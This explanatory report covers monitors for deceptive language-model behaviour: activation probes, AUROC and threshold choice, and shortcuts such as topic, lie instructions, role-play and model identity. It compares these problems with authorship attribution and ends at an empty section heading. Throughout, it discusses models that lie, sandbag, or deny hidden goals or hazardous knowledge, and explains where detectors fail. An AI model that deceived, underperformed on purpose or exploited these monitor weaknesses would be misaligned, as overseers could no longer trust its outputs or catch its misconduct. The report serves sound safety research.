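# Separating process from content in monitors for deceptive or manipulative model behavior

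## What deception monitors read, and what process and content mean

A deception monitor is a system that watches a language model and flags when the model appears to be misleading someone. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it may be answering questions, writing code or operating other software with little supervision. Developers build many monitors by labeling examples of deceptive and honest outputs and using an algorithm to find a rule that separates the two groups, though that rule may have nothing to do with deceit.

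Suppose an engineer trains a detector to distinguish answers in which a model lied about a company's finances from honest answers on assorted other subjects. Words such as "revenue" and "liabilities" are common in the deceptive answers and rare in the honest ones, so the detector can score perfectly on these examples by recognizing financial language. A detector that does this would flag an honest summary of a balance sheet and miss a false assurance that two cleaning products are safe to mix. Researchers have recorded both kinds of error in real detectors. Scholars who try to identify who wrote an anonymous text have long struggled with the same problem, because authors differ in what they write about as well as in how they write.

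### Three kinds of monitor

The oldest kind of deception monitor is a classifier that works on text alone. It turns a statement into numbers, such as counts of particular words, and learns from labelled examples which numbers go with lying. Most of this work concerns human lies, such as fake reviews. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports from 25 years and pooled the results of 3,653 classifiers. Average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the arrival of large language models had not raised it. The adjusted estimate was 81.1% for classifiers tested on held-back parts of their own dataset and 76.4% for those tested on a different one.

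A second approach instructs another language model to judge the transcript. In *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), such judges rated how suspicious each step of an agent's work was, from 0 to 100. A judge may see only the model's answers and actions, or also the reasoning the model writes before acting. This approach needs no labelled examples of lies, which removes one way a monitor could learn to treat finance as a sign of deceit, though the judge's own training may have left similar associations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes separate text-based monitors as standard for the most advanced models, but gives the delay and computing cost of running them as reasons to look for an alternative.

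That alternative is the probe, a small classifier that works on the model's activations. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each of its layers, the successive stages of its processing. Since the model computes them anyway, a probe needs very little extra computation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a probe that detected high-stakes conversations about as well as specially trained language-model monitors, with up to a million times less computation. A probe might also catch a lie that can't be detected from the text.

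### How a linear probe turns activations into a verdict

The simplest probe computes

s = w · h + b

Here h is the activation vector at one token and one layer. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model that many of these experiments use, it holds 8,192 numbers. The vector w has the same length and holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. A higher s counts as stronger evidence of deception. Training usually uses logistic regression, which converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. This procedure doesn't specify what w should represent, so if a direction that tracks finance fits the labels, logistic regression will use it.

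A probe scores each token in an answer separately, and the usual way to combine the scores is to average them: for T tokens, the answer's score is (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)/T. Because each token's score is a linear function of its activations, this equals the score of the average activation vector. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) therefore averages the activations over the response first and applies the probe once. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) leaves the last five tokens out of the average, so that the score does not depend on whether a statement such as "The blue whale is the…" ends truly or falsely. Averaging dilutes one short lie in a long answer. Taking the highest token score avoids this but lets a single odd token set off the alarm.

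Researchers mostly judge a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one. If three deceptive answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer. The deceptive answer scores higher in ten of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and a value near 0 means the monitor ranks the answers backwards.

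AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks answers, but the monitor also needs a threshold to flag them. With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor in the example catches two of the three lies and flags one of the four honest answers (a false-positive rate of 25%). Real deployments need a far lower rate. If a model gives a million answers a day and a thousand of them are deceptive, a monitor that catches every lie at a false-positive rate of 1% still raises 9,990 false alarms a day, along with 1,000 correct ones.

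A detector with a good AUROC can also miss every lie at a given threshold. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on answers in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct denied knowing something hazardous that it had elsewhere shown it knew. The probe ranked these lies well, with an AUROC of 0.936, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of the model's answers to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the 139 lies. The lies scored higher than most honest answers from the same scenario but still fell below the threshold, which was set on other material. For a different detector, pooling token scores by taking the highest instead of the average raised the share of lies caught from 41% to 55%, while AUROC barely changed.

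The same experiments include a real case that closely resembles the undetected chemistry lie. A probe at an earlier layer of the model scored 0.93 on lies about insider trading but 0.12 on false denials of hazardous knowledge, which means that on the denials it scored the honest answer higher in about seven of every eight pairs. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer had the opposite weakness, scoring 0.338 on insider trading. Both probes learned from plain factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and neither learned from lies about finance, so something other than subject matter must have caused the errors.

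### Lies, deception and manipulation

A speaker lies by asserting something they believe to be false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from the philosopher Don Fallis. Under it, a model that repeats a popular error in good faith is not lying, and a model with a mistaken belief can lie by saying something that happens to be true. Whether language models have beliefs at all is a hard question, so experimenters instead use what a model says consistently when nothing gives it a reason to say otherwise. Von Klinski and colleagues measured this by asking each question five times under a plain assistant prompt.

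*Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019) defines deception as trying to make someone believe a proposition that you believe to be false. This doesn't require a false statement. Suppose Bob asks where Jim is, and Alice, who saw Jim eat lunch and leave, answers that she saw him in the cafeteria. Her answer is true, but she expects Bob to go and look there. Lying without deceiving is also possible, for instance when a user asks a model to play a dishonest character and knows what to expect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) narrows the idea to strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. This includes a poker player's bluff, which depends on what the opponent will think, but not a stick insect's camouflage, which fools predators merely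 by the insect's shape.

The definition of deception determines what a monitor can be expected to catch. Hollinsworth and colleagues train their probes only on statements that the model believes to be false, so they do not have to establish intent. They say that Alice's answer therefore falls outside what the probes target. Manipulation is broader still, and its definition is contested. Roughly, it means steering what people believe, feel or do by bypassing their judgment, with or without falsehoods.

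### Process and content

The process behind an output is how and why the model produced it, meaning the relation between what the model believes, what it says, and what it tries to make someone believe or do. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment about a machine that tosses two coins. The first determines whether it trades on inside information, and the second determines whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and stays silent, which looks exactly like a cover-up. But the tosses are independent, and nothing in the machine selects silence because it would mislead anyone, so the process behind the output is not deceptive.

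Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the reverse case, keeping the text fixed and varying the process. They used two differently trained models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so the same words are a lie from that model and honest from the other. A monitor given only those words could not tell the two apart, but a probe on the activations did so with an AUROC of 0.995.

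Content is a text's subject matter, scenario and format, along with the wording of the prompt that led to it. The scenario needs checking as much as the subject matter does. Natarajan and colleagues describe a test in which the model played a Boeing spokesperson and an airline executive asked whether the company had known about software faults before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but a standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, possibly because it had learned to respond to situations where a speaker has reason to lie.

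The topic of the lies has little effect on how well some probes work. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one field (geography, science or history) separated lies from truths perfectly in the other two, but all the lies shared a template that the probes may have learned instead. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of honest and dishonest prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the set of facts in the training data. They conclude that such probes detect the intent to deceive, not the topic.

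The second half of that conclusion is well supported, but the first is less secure, because a probe that had only learned to recognize a dishonest instruction would depend on the prompt just as heavily. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that several published probes learned from data in which the system prompt, the standing instruction before a conversation, reveals the label. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports detector scores between 0.90 and 1.00 when an inserted instruction had told the model to deceive, and between 0.53 and 0.72 when the model deceived without one. This gap is roughly what one would expect if the detectors had learned to spot the instruction, which is why this report treats prompt wording as content.

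### The comparison with authorship

Authorship attribution is the task of deciding which of several candidates wrote a text, and authorship verification is the task of deciding whether two texts have the same author. Systems for both tasks rely on writing habits such as punctuation, sentence structure and the frequency of small words like "of" and "but". Wang (2026), in *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, cites systems that exceed 90% accuracy with 50 candidates and a few thousand words from each, and one that ranked the right author first among 100,000 bloggers about one time in five. But if one candidate writes about football and another about tax, a classifier can succeed by recognizing the topic. Wang notes that even after two decades of research on changes of topic and genre, it is often unclear whether a system has recognized the author or the circumstances in which the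 author wrote.

Detecting deception is fairly similar to identifying the author of a text. The state of being deceptive or honest corresponds to the author, and the subject, scenario, format and prompt wording correspond to the topic. Any trace the deceptive process leaves in the words or activations corresponds to the author's style. Gröndahl and Asokan drew this parallel when they asked whether deception leaves a stylistic trace comparable to an author's. They surveyed studies of human text and found no evidence of one that holds across subjects. For example, five studies linked deceptive writing to frequent use of "I" and "we", while four linked it to rare use. Their survey does not settle whether activations hold a trace that words lack.

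The comparison is weakest on labels. Someone usually knows who wrote a blog post or a newspaper column, so researchers can check an attribution, but they can seldom check whether a statement was deceptive. Only about one in eight of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. In another 38%, researchers told participants to lie or be honest but had little control over what they made up, and in 26%, researchers inferred the label from something else, such as raters' impressions. For language models, the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals, and researchers disagree about how to establish either.

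The two fields also differ in how much text they have to work with. An author's habits recur over thousands of words, so an analyst can average out chance variation between pages, though some linguists argue that these habits reflect the kind of text a person writes more than the person. A lie is a single act that may be only one word long, such as "No", and the same model, with the same habits, also produces honest answers. But deception researchers can run a model twice with one sentence of the prompt changed and compare the results, which isn't possible with a human author.

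The most fundamental difference is that a lie is partly defined by what it says. An essay's commas and conjunctions may be enough to identify its author even with every noun and verb blanked out, but the same treatment of "The company has no debt" leaves nothing that could be true or false. The monitor should give no weight to subject matter as a cue, but it still has to compare what the answer asserts with what the model believes. Gröndahl and Asokan reached a similar view about human text, recommending that detectors compare what different texts say rather than look for a deceptive style.

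## How a detector learns the subject instead of the deception

The finance detector described earlier relied on a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the labels in the training data but isn't the property the detector is meant to find. A detector gains more from a shortcut when the cue correlates more closely with the label.

### The argument from conditional probability

A topic can affect even the letters an author seems to prefer. Wang points out that if a writer's known texts are about theater, the letter pair "th" will be unusually common in them. A classifier may then favor texts about theater or theory over the writer's own texts on other subjects. Whether a topic helps to identify an author depends on two probabilities. P(T) is the share of all the texts that are about topic T, and P(T | A) is the share of author A's texts that are about it. If the two are equal for every author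 and topic, the topic gives no help in identifying the author. If they differ, it does, and Bayes' rule shows how much:

P(A | T) = P(A) × P(T | A) / P(T)

Suppose a classifier must decide which of two authors wrote a text. They wrote equal numbers of texts, and author A writes only about action films, which the other author never covers. If T is the topic of action films, then P(A) = 0.5, P(T | A) = 1 and P(T) = 0.5, so Bayes' rule gives P(A | T) = 1. The classifier can identify the author from the topic alone, even if the two authors have identical styles. The same rule applies when A stands for "deceptive" instead of an author. Whenever a subject is more common among the deceptive examples than in the dataset as a whole, a detector can do better by treating it as a sign of deceit.

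### A worked example

Take 1,000 transcripts, half of them deceptive. Finance is the subject of 450 of the 500 deceptive transcripts (90%) and 50 of the 500 honest ones (10%). Now consider a rule that gives every finance transcript a score of 1 and every other transcript a score of 0. To find its AUROC, compare each deceptive transcript with each honest one, which makes 250,000 pairs, and count a tie as half a success:

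- In 450 × 450 = 202,500 pairs, only the deceptive transcript is about finance, so the rule ranks the pair correctly.
- In 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, only the honest transcript is about finance, so the rule ranks the pair backwards.
- In the other 45,000 pairs the scores are equal, which adds 22,500.

The AUROC is therefore (202,500 + 22,500)/250,000 = 0.9. In general, if a share p of the deceptive transcripts and a share q of the honest ones are about finance, the AUROC is (1 + p − q)/2. It is 0.5 when finance is equally common in both groups, and 0.1 when the association is reversed (p = 0.1, q = 0.9). The same rule, which is unrelated to lying, produces all three values.

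Testing on a held-out random fifth of the transcripts would not expose the problem, because finance would be about as common among the deceptive transcripts there as among those in the rest. Even a deliberate attempt to separate the subjects can fail. Wang cites audits that found closely similar topics on both sides of splits labelled "cross-topic". Reversing the association between subject and deception is more revealing. *The Topic Confusion Task* (Altakrori, Cheung and Fung, 2021) proposed a similar test for authorship, switching which author goes with which topic to tell whether errors come from a failure to capture style or from the change of topic.

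Real training data may also contain some trace of the deception itself, but a detector can still rely more on the subject. Suppose a second cue responds to deception on any subject and is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the subject. Given enough data, logistic regression weights each cue by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the subject and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the deception cue. It adds a cue's weight if the cue points to deception and subtracts it otherwise, so the subject determines the classification whenever the two cues disagree. A lie about cleaning products that triggers the deception cue scores 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, which converts to a 31% probability of deception. An honest summary of a balance sheet that doesn't trigger the cue scores +0.81, or 69%.

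The table gives the AUROC of three detectors on this hypothetical data.

| Detector | Finance mostly deceptive, as in training | Subjects balanced | Finance mostly honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Both cues, weighted as above | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Deception cue only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A developer who had only the first column would choose the detector that uses both cues. Once finance stopped being a sign of lying, that detector would do worse than the deception cue alone.

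### Swapped fandoms and parallel Bibles

Bischoff, Deckers and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis*, ran the reversed test on real authors. They collected 5.8 million pieces of fan fiction, stories that fans write with the characters and setting of an existing work such as Harry Potter. They treated each original work, or fandom, as one domain. In each trial, a classifier learned to distinguish two authors from 200 passages by each, about 500 words long. The first author's passages all came from one fandom and the second author's all came from another. The ordinary test kept the same pairing of authors and fandoms, while the swapped test used passages that each author had written in the other's fandom.

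The classifiers counted character trigrams, runs of three characters such as "ing", which authorship researchers had widely accepted as a measure of style. With naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up the evidence from each trigram separately, accuracy fell from 100% in the ordinary test to 44.6% in the swapped one. With a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates the two authors, it fell from 98.9% to 67.4%. A classifier that relied on the fandom alone would have got every swapped passage wrong, so with naive Bayes the author's habits outweighed the fandom in a little under half of the passages.

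The trigrams did contain information about the authors, but the first set of classifiers had an easier cue available. When both authors wrote equally in both fandoms, naive Bayes reached 95.3% with the same features, and in a similar experiment it reached 91.7% on a third fandom that was not in the training data.

Bischoff and colleagues also tried adding a few exceptions, training the classifiers on 600 passages by each author in that author's usual fandom and 10 in the other author's. The support vector machine now scored 83.9% in the swapped test, but naive Bayes scored only 51.5%. The results probably differ because ten passages barely change the trigram frequencies that naive Bayes depends on, whereas a support vector machine sets its boundary mainly by the passages that are hardest to classify. These trials also used three times as much text as the earlier ones, which may account for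 some of the support vector machine's improvement.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, varied the strength of the shortcut by degrees. They used English translations of the Bible, in which the same passages appear in different styles, and trained a language model called RoBERTa-large to recognize the translation. They measured how much content the translations shared by

α = 1 − I(C; S)/H(S)

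Here C is the passage and S is the translation. H(S) is the uncertainty about the translation before reading anything, and I(C; S) is how much knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. α is 0 when each translation has its own passages, so that the passage identifies the translation, and 1 when every translation has the same passages, so that the passage gives no information about the translation. With subject in place of passage, the finance dataset would score about 0.47 on the same scale.

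With two translations, a classifier trained at α = 0 scored 94.9% when tested on translations of different passages and 55.3% when tested on translations of the same passages. A classifier trained at α = 1 scored 87.4% and 86.7% on the same two tests. As in the hypothetical table, the classifier with the shortcut did better on the test that resembled its training data and much worse on the other. Training on partly overlapping passages also helped, but less. Classifiers trained at α = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 scored 65.4%, 75.5% and 81.8% on fully shared passages.

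Liu and colleagues then checked how much information about the passage remained inside each classifier. They took its internal representation of a passage in one translation and tried to find the matching passage in another. This worked more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained at α = 0 and less than 10% of the time for those trained at α = 1. Passages were easy to match at the start of training for all the classifiers, but those trained on shared content gradually lost the information. Training a linear probe, however, doesn't change the monitored model. Information about the subject stays in the activations, and balanced data can at most produce probe weights that ignore it.

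### Detectors that recognized the model

The best-documented shortcuts in lie detectors involve features other than the subject, such as which model wrote the text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to appear less capable. Their probes used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize a text, so they didn't need access to the suspect model's activations. The probes caught 89% of the sandbagging in an evaluation that mixed text from different models. When the deceptive and honest text came from the same model, they caught 2% (95% confidence interval 0% to 8%).

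The probes were also highly accurate at separating one model's honest answers from another's, though none of those answers were deceptive. Lin and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned to recognize the model. The fall in the share of lies caught is weaker evidence for this, because it could also mean that the threshold no longer suited the new data. The probes' shortcut relied on the stylistic habits that an authorship system tries to isolate, so blanking out the words that carry the topic would probably not have removed it.

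The same experiments showed a different shortcut in trusted monitoring, in which a model that developers trust rates how suspicious another model's answers look. The ratings were strongly related to whether an answer was wrong (correlation −0.66). A monitor for sandbagging can't rely on wrong answers, because a model that doesn't know the answer and a model that pretends not to know both get the question wrong.

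One alternative, cross-context consistency, held up better when Lin and colleagues controlled for these confounds, catching 67% of the sandbagging while wrongly flagging 5% of honest cases. *Same Question, Different Lies* introduces the method, which compares a model's answers to several rewordings of one question. A model that lacks an ability tends to be confused in the same way each time, whereas a model that feigns ignorance has to choose how to appear weak, and its choices vary. Because the method compares one model's answers to one question, it can't use the model's identity or the subject to identify sandbagging.

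### A detector that recognized recalled facts

Even when honest and deceptive examples come from the same model and cover matched subjects, they can differ in how the model produces them. The model retrieves something when it states a memorized fact but not when it makes up a falsehood. If all the honest examples are recalled facts, a detector can do well by recognizing recall instead of deception.

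A 2024 experiment suggests that this happened to a probe on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The probe was trained on pairs of facts and lies, and it easily distinguished new requests for facts from new requests for lies. It also flagged invented answers to unanswerable questions, such as what goes into a nonexistent potion. But it flagged short stories, correct computer code and correct arithmetic too. It responded much more strongly to a program that printed "do as i say" ten times than to one that printed "hello world", a common phrase in programming tutorials. Replacing dollars with a made-up unit in a simple subtraction problem also triggered it. The probe seemed to respond whenever the model did something other than retrieve a familiar fact.

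The experimenter partly fixed the problem by adding training pairs that contrasted fiction with lies and labeled the fiction honest. The retrained probe stopped flagging stories and still caught requested lies, but it continued to flag code and reasoning, and the difference between "do as i say" and "hello world" remained. It had learned an exception for stories rather than a better general distinction between lying and honesty. The evidence is limited because there were only about 20 fiction prompts, and the pattern may depend on the model. On Phi-3, another small model, the same kind of probe mostly ignored stories and code but also missed invented answers.

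Researchers at Anthropic found a similar limit with a larger set of lies. They induced open models to lie in 12 settings, then trained those models to report whether they had lied. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but the AUROC was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on types left out. Larger models often did better without training, when the researchers just asked them to judge.

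### What else can predict the label

A nuisance variable is any property that a detector should ignore but that may differ between the deceptive and honest examples. The table lists the ones most likely to matter in a deception dataset.

| Nuisance variable | How it can come to predict deception | A comparison that removes the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The lies are about finance and the honest answers are about assorted subjects | Lies and honest answers to the same questions |
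| Genre or task | The lies are inventions and the honest answers are recalled facts | Honest stories, code and reasoning alongside the lies |
| Role-play | A character tells the lies and a plain assistant tells the truth | Both kinds of answer from the same character |
| Instruction to lie | Only the deceptive examples follow an order to deceive | Both kinds of answer after the same prompt |
| Source model | One model wrote the lies and another wrote the honest answers | Both kinds of answer from one model |
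| Length | The lies are long cover stories and the honest answers are short | Answers of similar length |
| Correctness | Every lie is false and every honest answer is true | Honest mistakes, and true statements meant to mislead |

Authorship researchers make similar comparisons, for instance by training on text by different authors in the same conversation. Their results also suggest that genre may cause more trouble than topic. In an experiment Wang describes, 21 students each wrote in six genres on six topics. A classifier identified the writer 94% of the time when the topic was absent from its training data, but only 82% of the time when the genre was absent.

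The instruction to lie is a particularly strong cue for probes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested probes that had learned to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions, using inserted replies that gave no answer and so could not be lies. The probes still separated the replies by the preceding instruction. When the model wrote its own replies in a game, the same kind of probe did not rank the actual lies consistently.

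An instruction unrelated to lying can mislead a probe. Von Klinski and colleagues asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to answer in square brackets. They supplied two answers: "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. On such answers, all but one of the published probes they tested tended to rank the correct answer as more deceptive than the wrong one, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranked answers backwards on other tests. Models are trained both to tell the truth and to follow instructions, so a probe can easily mistake disobedience for dishonesty.

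The role-play cue had a comparable effect. Von Klinski and colleagues had models answer factual questions both as a plain assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They tested a published probe that reads the model's activations at its reply when it is asked whether it has just lied. The probe scored 0.901 when each answer stayed under the prompt that produced it, but 0.328 when both answers were placed under the character's prompt.

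They then trained a new probe on data that included deliberate exceptions, much like the reverse examples in the fan-fiction experiment. For some questions, the system prompt ordered the model to give the false answer, so the honest reply was the disobedient one. The new probe scored 1.000 on the bracket test, which is unsurprising because its training data targeted obedience. Its score of 0.976 with both answers under the character's prompt is more impressive, since it had seen no such characters in training.

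Removing every cue this way would take a lot of data. Seven nuisance variables with two values each make 128 combinations, or 256 when each needs both deceptive and honest examples, so 1,000 transcripts would provide about four of each kind. Balancing also works only for variables someone has thought of. On a different model, Gemma 4 31B, the probe for whether the model lied scored nearly 1 on the bracket test and on two others that von Klinski and colleagues designed to expose particular shortcuts. But it scored 0.171 when both answers were given under the character's prompt, and the researchers infer that at least one cue remains unidentified.

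## Features of writing that hold when the topic changes

A developer can give the detector only features that hardly vary with the subject, instead of balancing the training data. The detector then has little chance to learn the subject, even from unbalanced data. Researchers have looked for such features in authors' writing since the 19th century, and have done fairly well. The search for wording that marks a lie on any subject has gone badly.

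### Function words

Function words are words such as "the", "of", "but" and "would", which hold a sentence together and reveal little about its subject. They looked like ideal markers of style because they occur often and in almost every text, and writers seem to choose them without much thought. Wang describes a test in which eight Dutch students each wrote nine texts on set topics. A classifier using the frequencies of 60 function words could tell which of two students had written a text 81.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The texts matched in topic and genre, so the classifier could not have used either to identify the writer.

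This result shows that function words differ between authors, but not that they stay the same when an author changes subject. Mikros and Argiri (2007), whose study Wang discusses, tested this by using the same measures to predict both author and topic. They used Greek newspaper articles by two authors who each wrote about both culture and politics. A classifier using all the measures identified the author 96% of the time and the topic 79.5% of the time. If the measures had captured only style, the topic figure would have been close to 50%. Four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic.

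Sentence length did not differ overall between the culture and politics articles, but the author who wrote longer sentences on one topic wrote shorter ones on the other. A classifier trained on sentence length in the culture articles would therefore have picked the wrong author for the politics articles.

Mikros and Argiri then kept only the 22 measures that were neutral between the topics. Topic classification accuracy fell to 49%, or chance level, while author classification accuracy fell only to 93%. Most of the information about the author evidently did not depend on the topic. But the evidence comes from two authors and two topics, and measures that are neutral between culture and politics may not be neutral between politics and sport.

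The same procedure could be used on a deception monitor. A developer would train one classifier to predict deception from a set of features and another to predict the topic from the same features, then remove features until the topic classifier did no better than chance. Testing features one at a time would be less reliable, because several features that each reveal little about the topic can reveal it together.

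Genre affects function words too. Wang cites a study of weblogs in which diary entries used more "I" and "we", while entries that commented on outside material used more third person. This difference explained patterns that might otherwise have been mistaken for differences between men and women. In another study, classifiers using function words and characters identified nine authors well when trained and tested within either classical or vernacular Chinese, but performed near chance when they were trained on an author's classical writing and tested on that author's vernacular writing.

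### Character n-grams and punctuation

Character n-grams are runs of n characters, like the trigrams in the fan-fiction experiment. They can reflect a writer's habits, such as British spelling, a preferred verb tense or the use of emoticons, but they can also reflect the topic. For example, the trigram "bio" is common in texts about biology.

Sapkota and colleagues (2015) sorted trigrams by position. In "the biologist, tired", "bio" begins a word, "olo" lies inside one, "ist" ends one, and "t, " (including the space) has punctuation in the middle. According to Wang, the most useful type depended on the test. On a collection of texts from a single domain, trigrams from inside words, which often belong to a word's stem, were among the best at 61.0% accuracy, and those with punctuation in the middle were the worst at 12.4%. On *Guardian* articles, where the training and test domains differed,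 trigrams with punctuation in the middle were the best at 46.1%. The collections differ in other ways, so only the order of the types is comparable.

Sapkota and colleagues could drop every character trigram that fell inside a word, covered a whole word or spanned two words without losing accuracy. Using only trigrams from word beginnings, word endings and punctuation, they scored 57.0% on one *Guardian* test and 48.0% on another, compared with 55.6% and 45.9% using all types. This smaller set still contains some topic information, since "bio" counts as a word beginning.

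Markov and colleagues (2018) improved on this by discarding rare trigrams. They started with trigrams from word beginnings, word endings and punctuation, and replaced numbers and names with placeholders, among other changes. This raised accuracy on *Guardian* articles about unfamiliar topics from 58.4% to 64.3%. They then raised the minimum number of occurrences for a trigram from 5 to 200, which left 341 trigrams, about 88% fewer, and increased accuracy to 73.2%. This is probably because a rare trigram often comes from one particular name or term, whereas a very common one occurs in texts on every subject. On a collection with a single topic, the full set of replacements lowered accuracy, presumably because names and numbers had helped identify the authors.

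Punctuation is perhaps the feature that depends least on topic, since a comma doesn't refer to anything. In a test with forty newspaper columnists, adding punctuation to word frequencies raised accuracy from 45% to 61%. However, an editor may have changed the punctuation in a published text. Gröndahl and Asokan also mention a large comparison in which punctuation performed best, probably because the texts happened to vary widely in their quotation marks.

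A feature that is less accurate on familiar material can be the better choice on unfamiliar material. Wang reports a study of 4,697 Reddit users in which 27 conventional features verified authorship with 87.3% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for 20 features of emoji use. When the training and test posts came from different forums, accuracy fell by 26.6 percentage points with the conventional features but hardly changed with the emoji features. All the users in the study used emoji, which limits how widely the method would work.

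### Syntax

Syntax is the arrangement of words into phrases and clauses. A system can record it as a tree or a sequence of parts of speech, leaving out the words themselves. Some researchers expected a writer's syntax to stay similar across topics because writers choose their words deliberately but use sentence patterns unconsciously.

Models of grammar have had mixed results. Raghavan and colleagues (2010) built a model of each author's grammar and compared it with a classifier that used words. On four sets of news articles with shared topics, the two did about equally well. On poetry, where the topics varied, the word classifier scored 56.36% and the grammar models scored between 78.18% and 87.27%. Sundararajan and Woodard (2018) tested a grammar model on *Guardian* articles. When the topic changed, it scored 24.14%, while a model of character sequences scored 70.41%.

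These findings don't strictly conflict, because the grammar models were compared with different alternatives. A classifier that uses words can lose a lot of accuracy when the topic changes, whereas a model of character sequences also captures word endings, punctuation and function words, which depend less on topic. Wang points out that syntax lost on three of the four main tasks in Sundararajan and Woodard, which researchers often cite as evidence that syntax is independent of topic. A newer grammar model, which starts by replacing selected content words with part-of-speech labels, ranked first on 7 of 12 collections.

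### Why no feature is free of topic by itself

Wang concludes that topic-independence depends on the feature, how a system encodes it, the rule that turns the encoded features into a score, and how researchers divide the texts between training and testing.

A study by Eder (2022) shows the effect of encoding. Researchers normally express a word's frequency as its share of all the words in a text. Eder instead divided the word's count by the combined count of that word and others close to it in meaning. If the word is "big", the new figure reflects how often the author prefers it to words such as "large", so an essay about elephants should no longer inflate it. On a collection of novels, this change raised F1 from 0.908 to 0.959 with the same list of words. (F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.)

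In the fan-fiction experiment, naive Bayes lost far more accuracy than the support vector machine on the same trigrams, so the scoring rule matters. The choice of training texts matters too. In an earlier study by Sapkota and colleagues, accuracy on a new topic improved in all 24 comparisons when each author's four training documents came from several topics instead of one, rising from 18.84% to 26.35% in one comparison. The features and the amount of text were the same, so the gain came from weakening the association between each author and a single subject.

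### Verbal cues to lying

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) traces most of the cues that detectors use to psychological theories about why liars might use language differently from people who tell the truth. According to one theory, inventing a story while keeping it consistent is hard work, so liars should write simpler sentences and use fewer words that draw distinctions, such as "except" and "without". According to another, real experiences leave memory traces of sights, sounds, places and times that invented ones lack. Liars may also leave out details that someone could check.

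The table lists five of the most common cues, the reason for each, and a finding that suggests the opposite. Most of these findings come from the studies that Gröndahl and Asokan surveyed.

| Proposed cue | Psychological reason | Contrary finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer first-person pronouns | Liars distance themselves from the lie | Fake hotel reviewers used "I" more than genuine ones |
| More negative emotion | Lying is stressful | Deceptive dating profiles had fewer negative emotion words |
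| Less detail | Liars have no real memory to draw on and avoid claims that others can check | Fake reviews by experts were highly detailed |
| More certainty | Liars overstate their case in order to persuade | Deceptive chief executives used more words of hesitation |
| Simpler language | Lying takes mental effort | Fake hotel reviewers wrote more complex language than genuine ones |

Some of the contradictions follow from the theories themselves. Gröndahl and Asokan attribute most of the cues to two tendencies, a wish to persuade and a lack of first-hand knowledge, which can have opposite effects on the same cue. Someone who reviews a hotel without having stayed there may avoid "I" because there is no visit to describe, or use it often to suggest that there was one. Because the theories can explain either result after the fact, they don't provide a rule that a detector could apply in advance.

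Emotional language depends on what the liar wants the reader to feel. Ott and colleagues found that fake positive hotel reviews contained more positive and fewer negative emotion words than genuine ones, while fake negative reviews contained more negative emotion words. They concluded that the words reflected the aim of the review rather than the distress of lying. A detector trained on either set would link negative emotion words to the wrong class in the other, even though both sets contain hotel reviews written by people instructed to deceive.

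The speaker's job and culture can also reverse a cue. In a study of conference calls about company finances, deception was associated with words of certainty among chief financial officers and with words of hesitation among chief executives. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which liars from individualistic cultures used fewer first-person pronouns, while liars from collectivistic cultures used more.

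Such cues can still be useful within a narrow field. Hancock and Markowitz compared the fraudulent and genuine papers of Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist who invented data. The fraudulent papers had more words such as "extreme" and "vastly" and fewer such as "slightly", and a model using features of this kind classified 71% of the papers correctly. But Hancock and Markowitz studied only one author and one kind of writing, and they cautioned against using the method widely.

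### The argument that deception leaves no general trace

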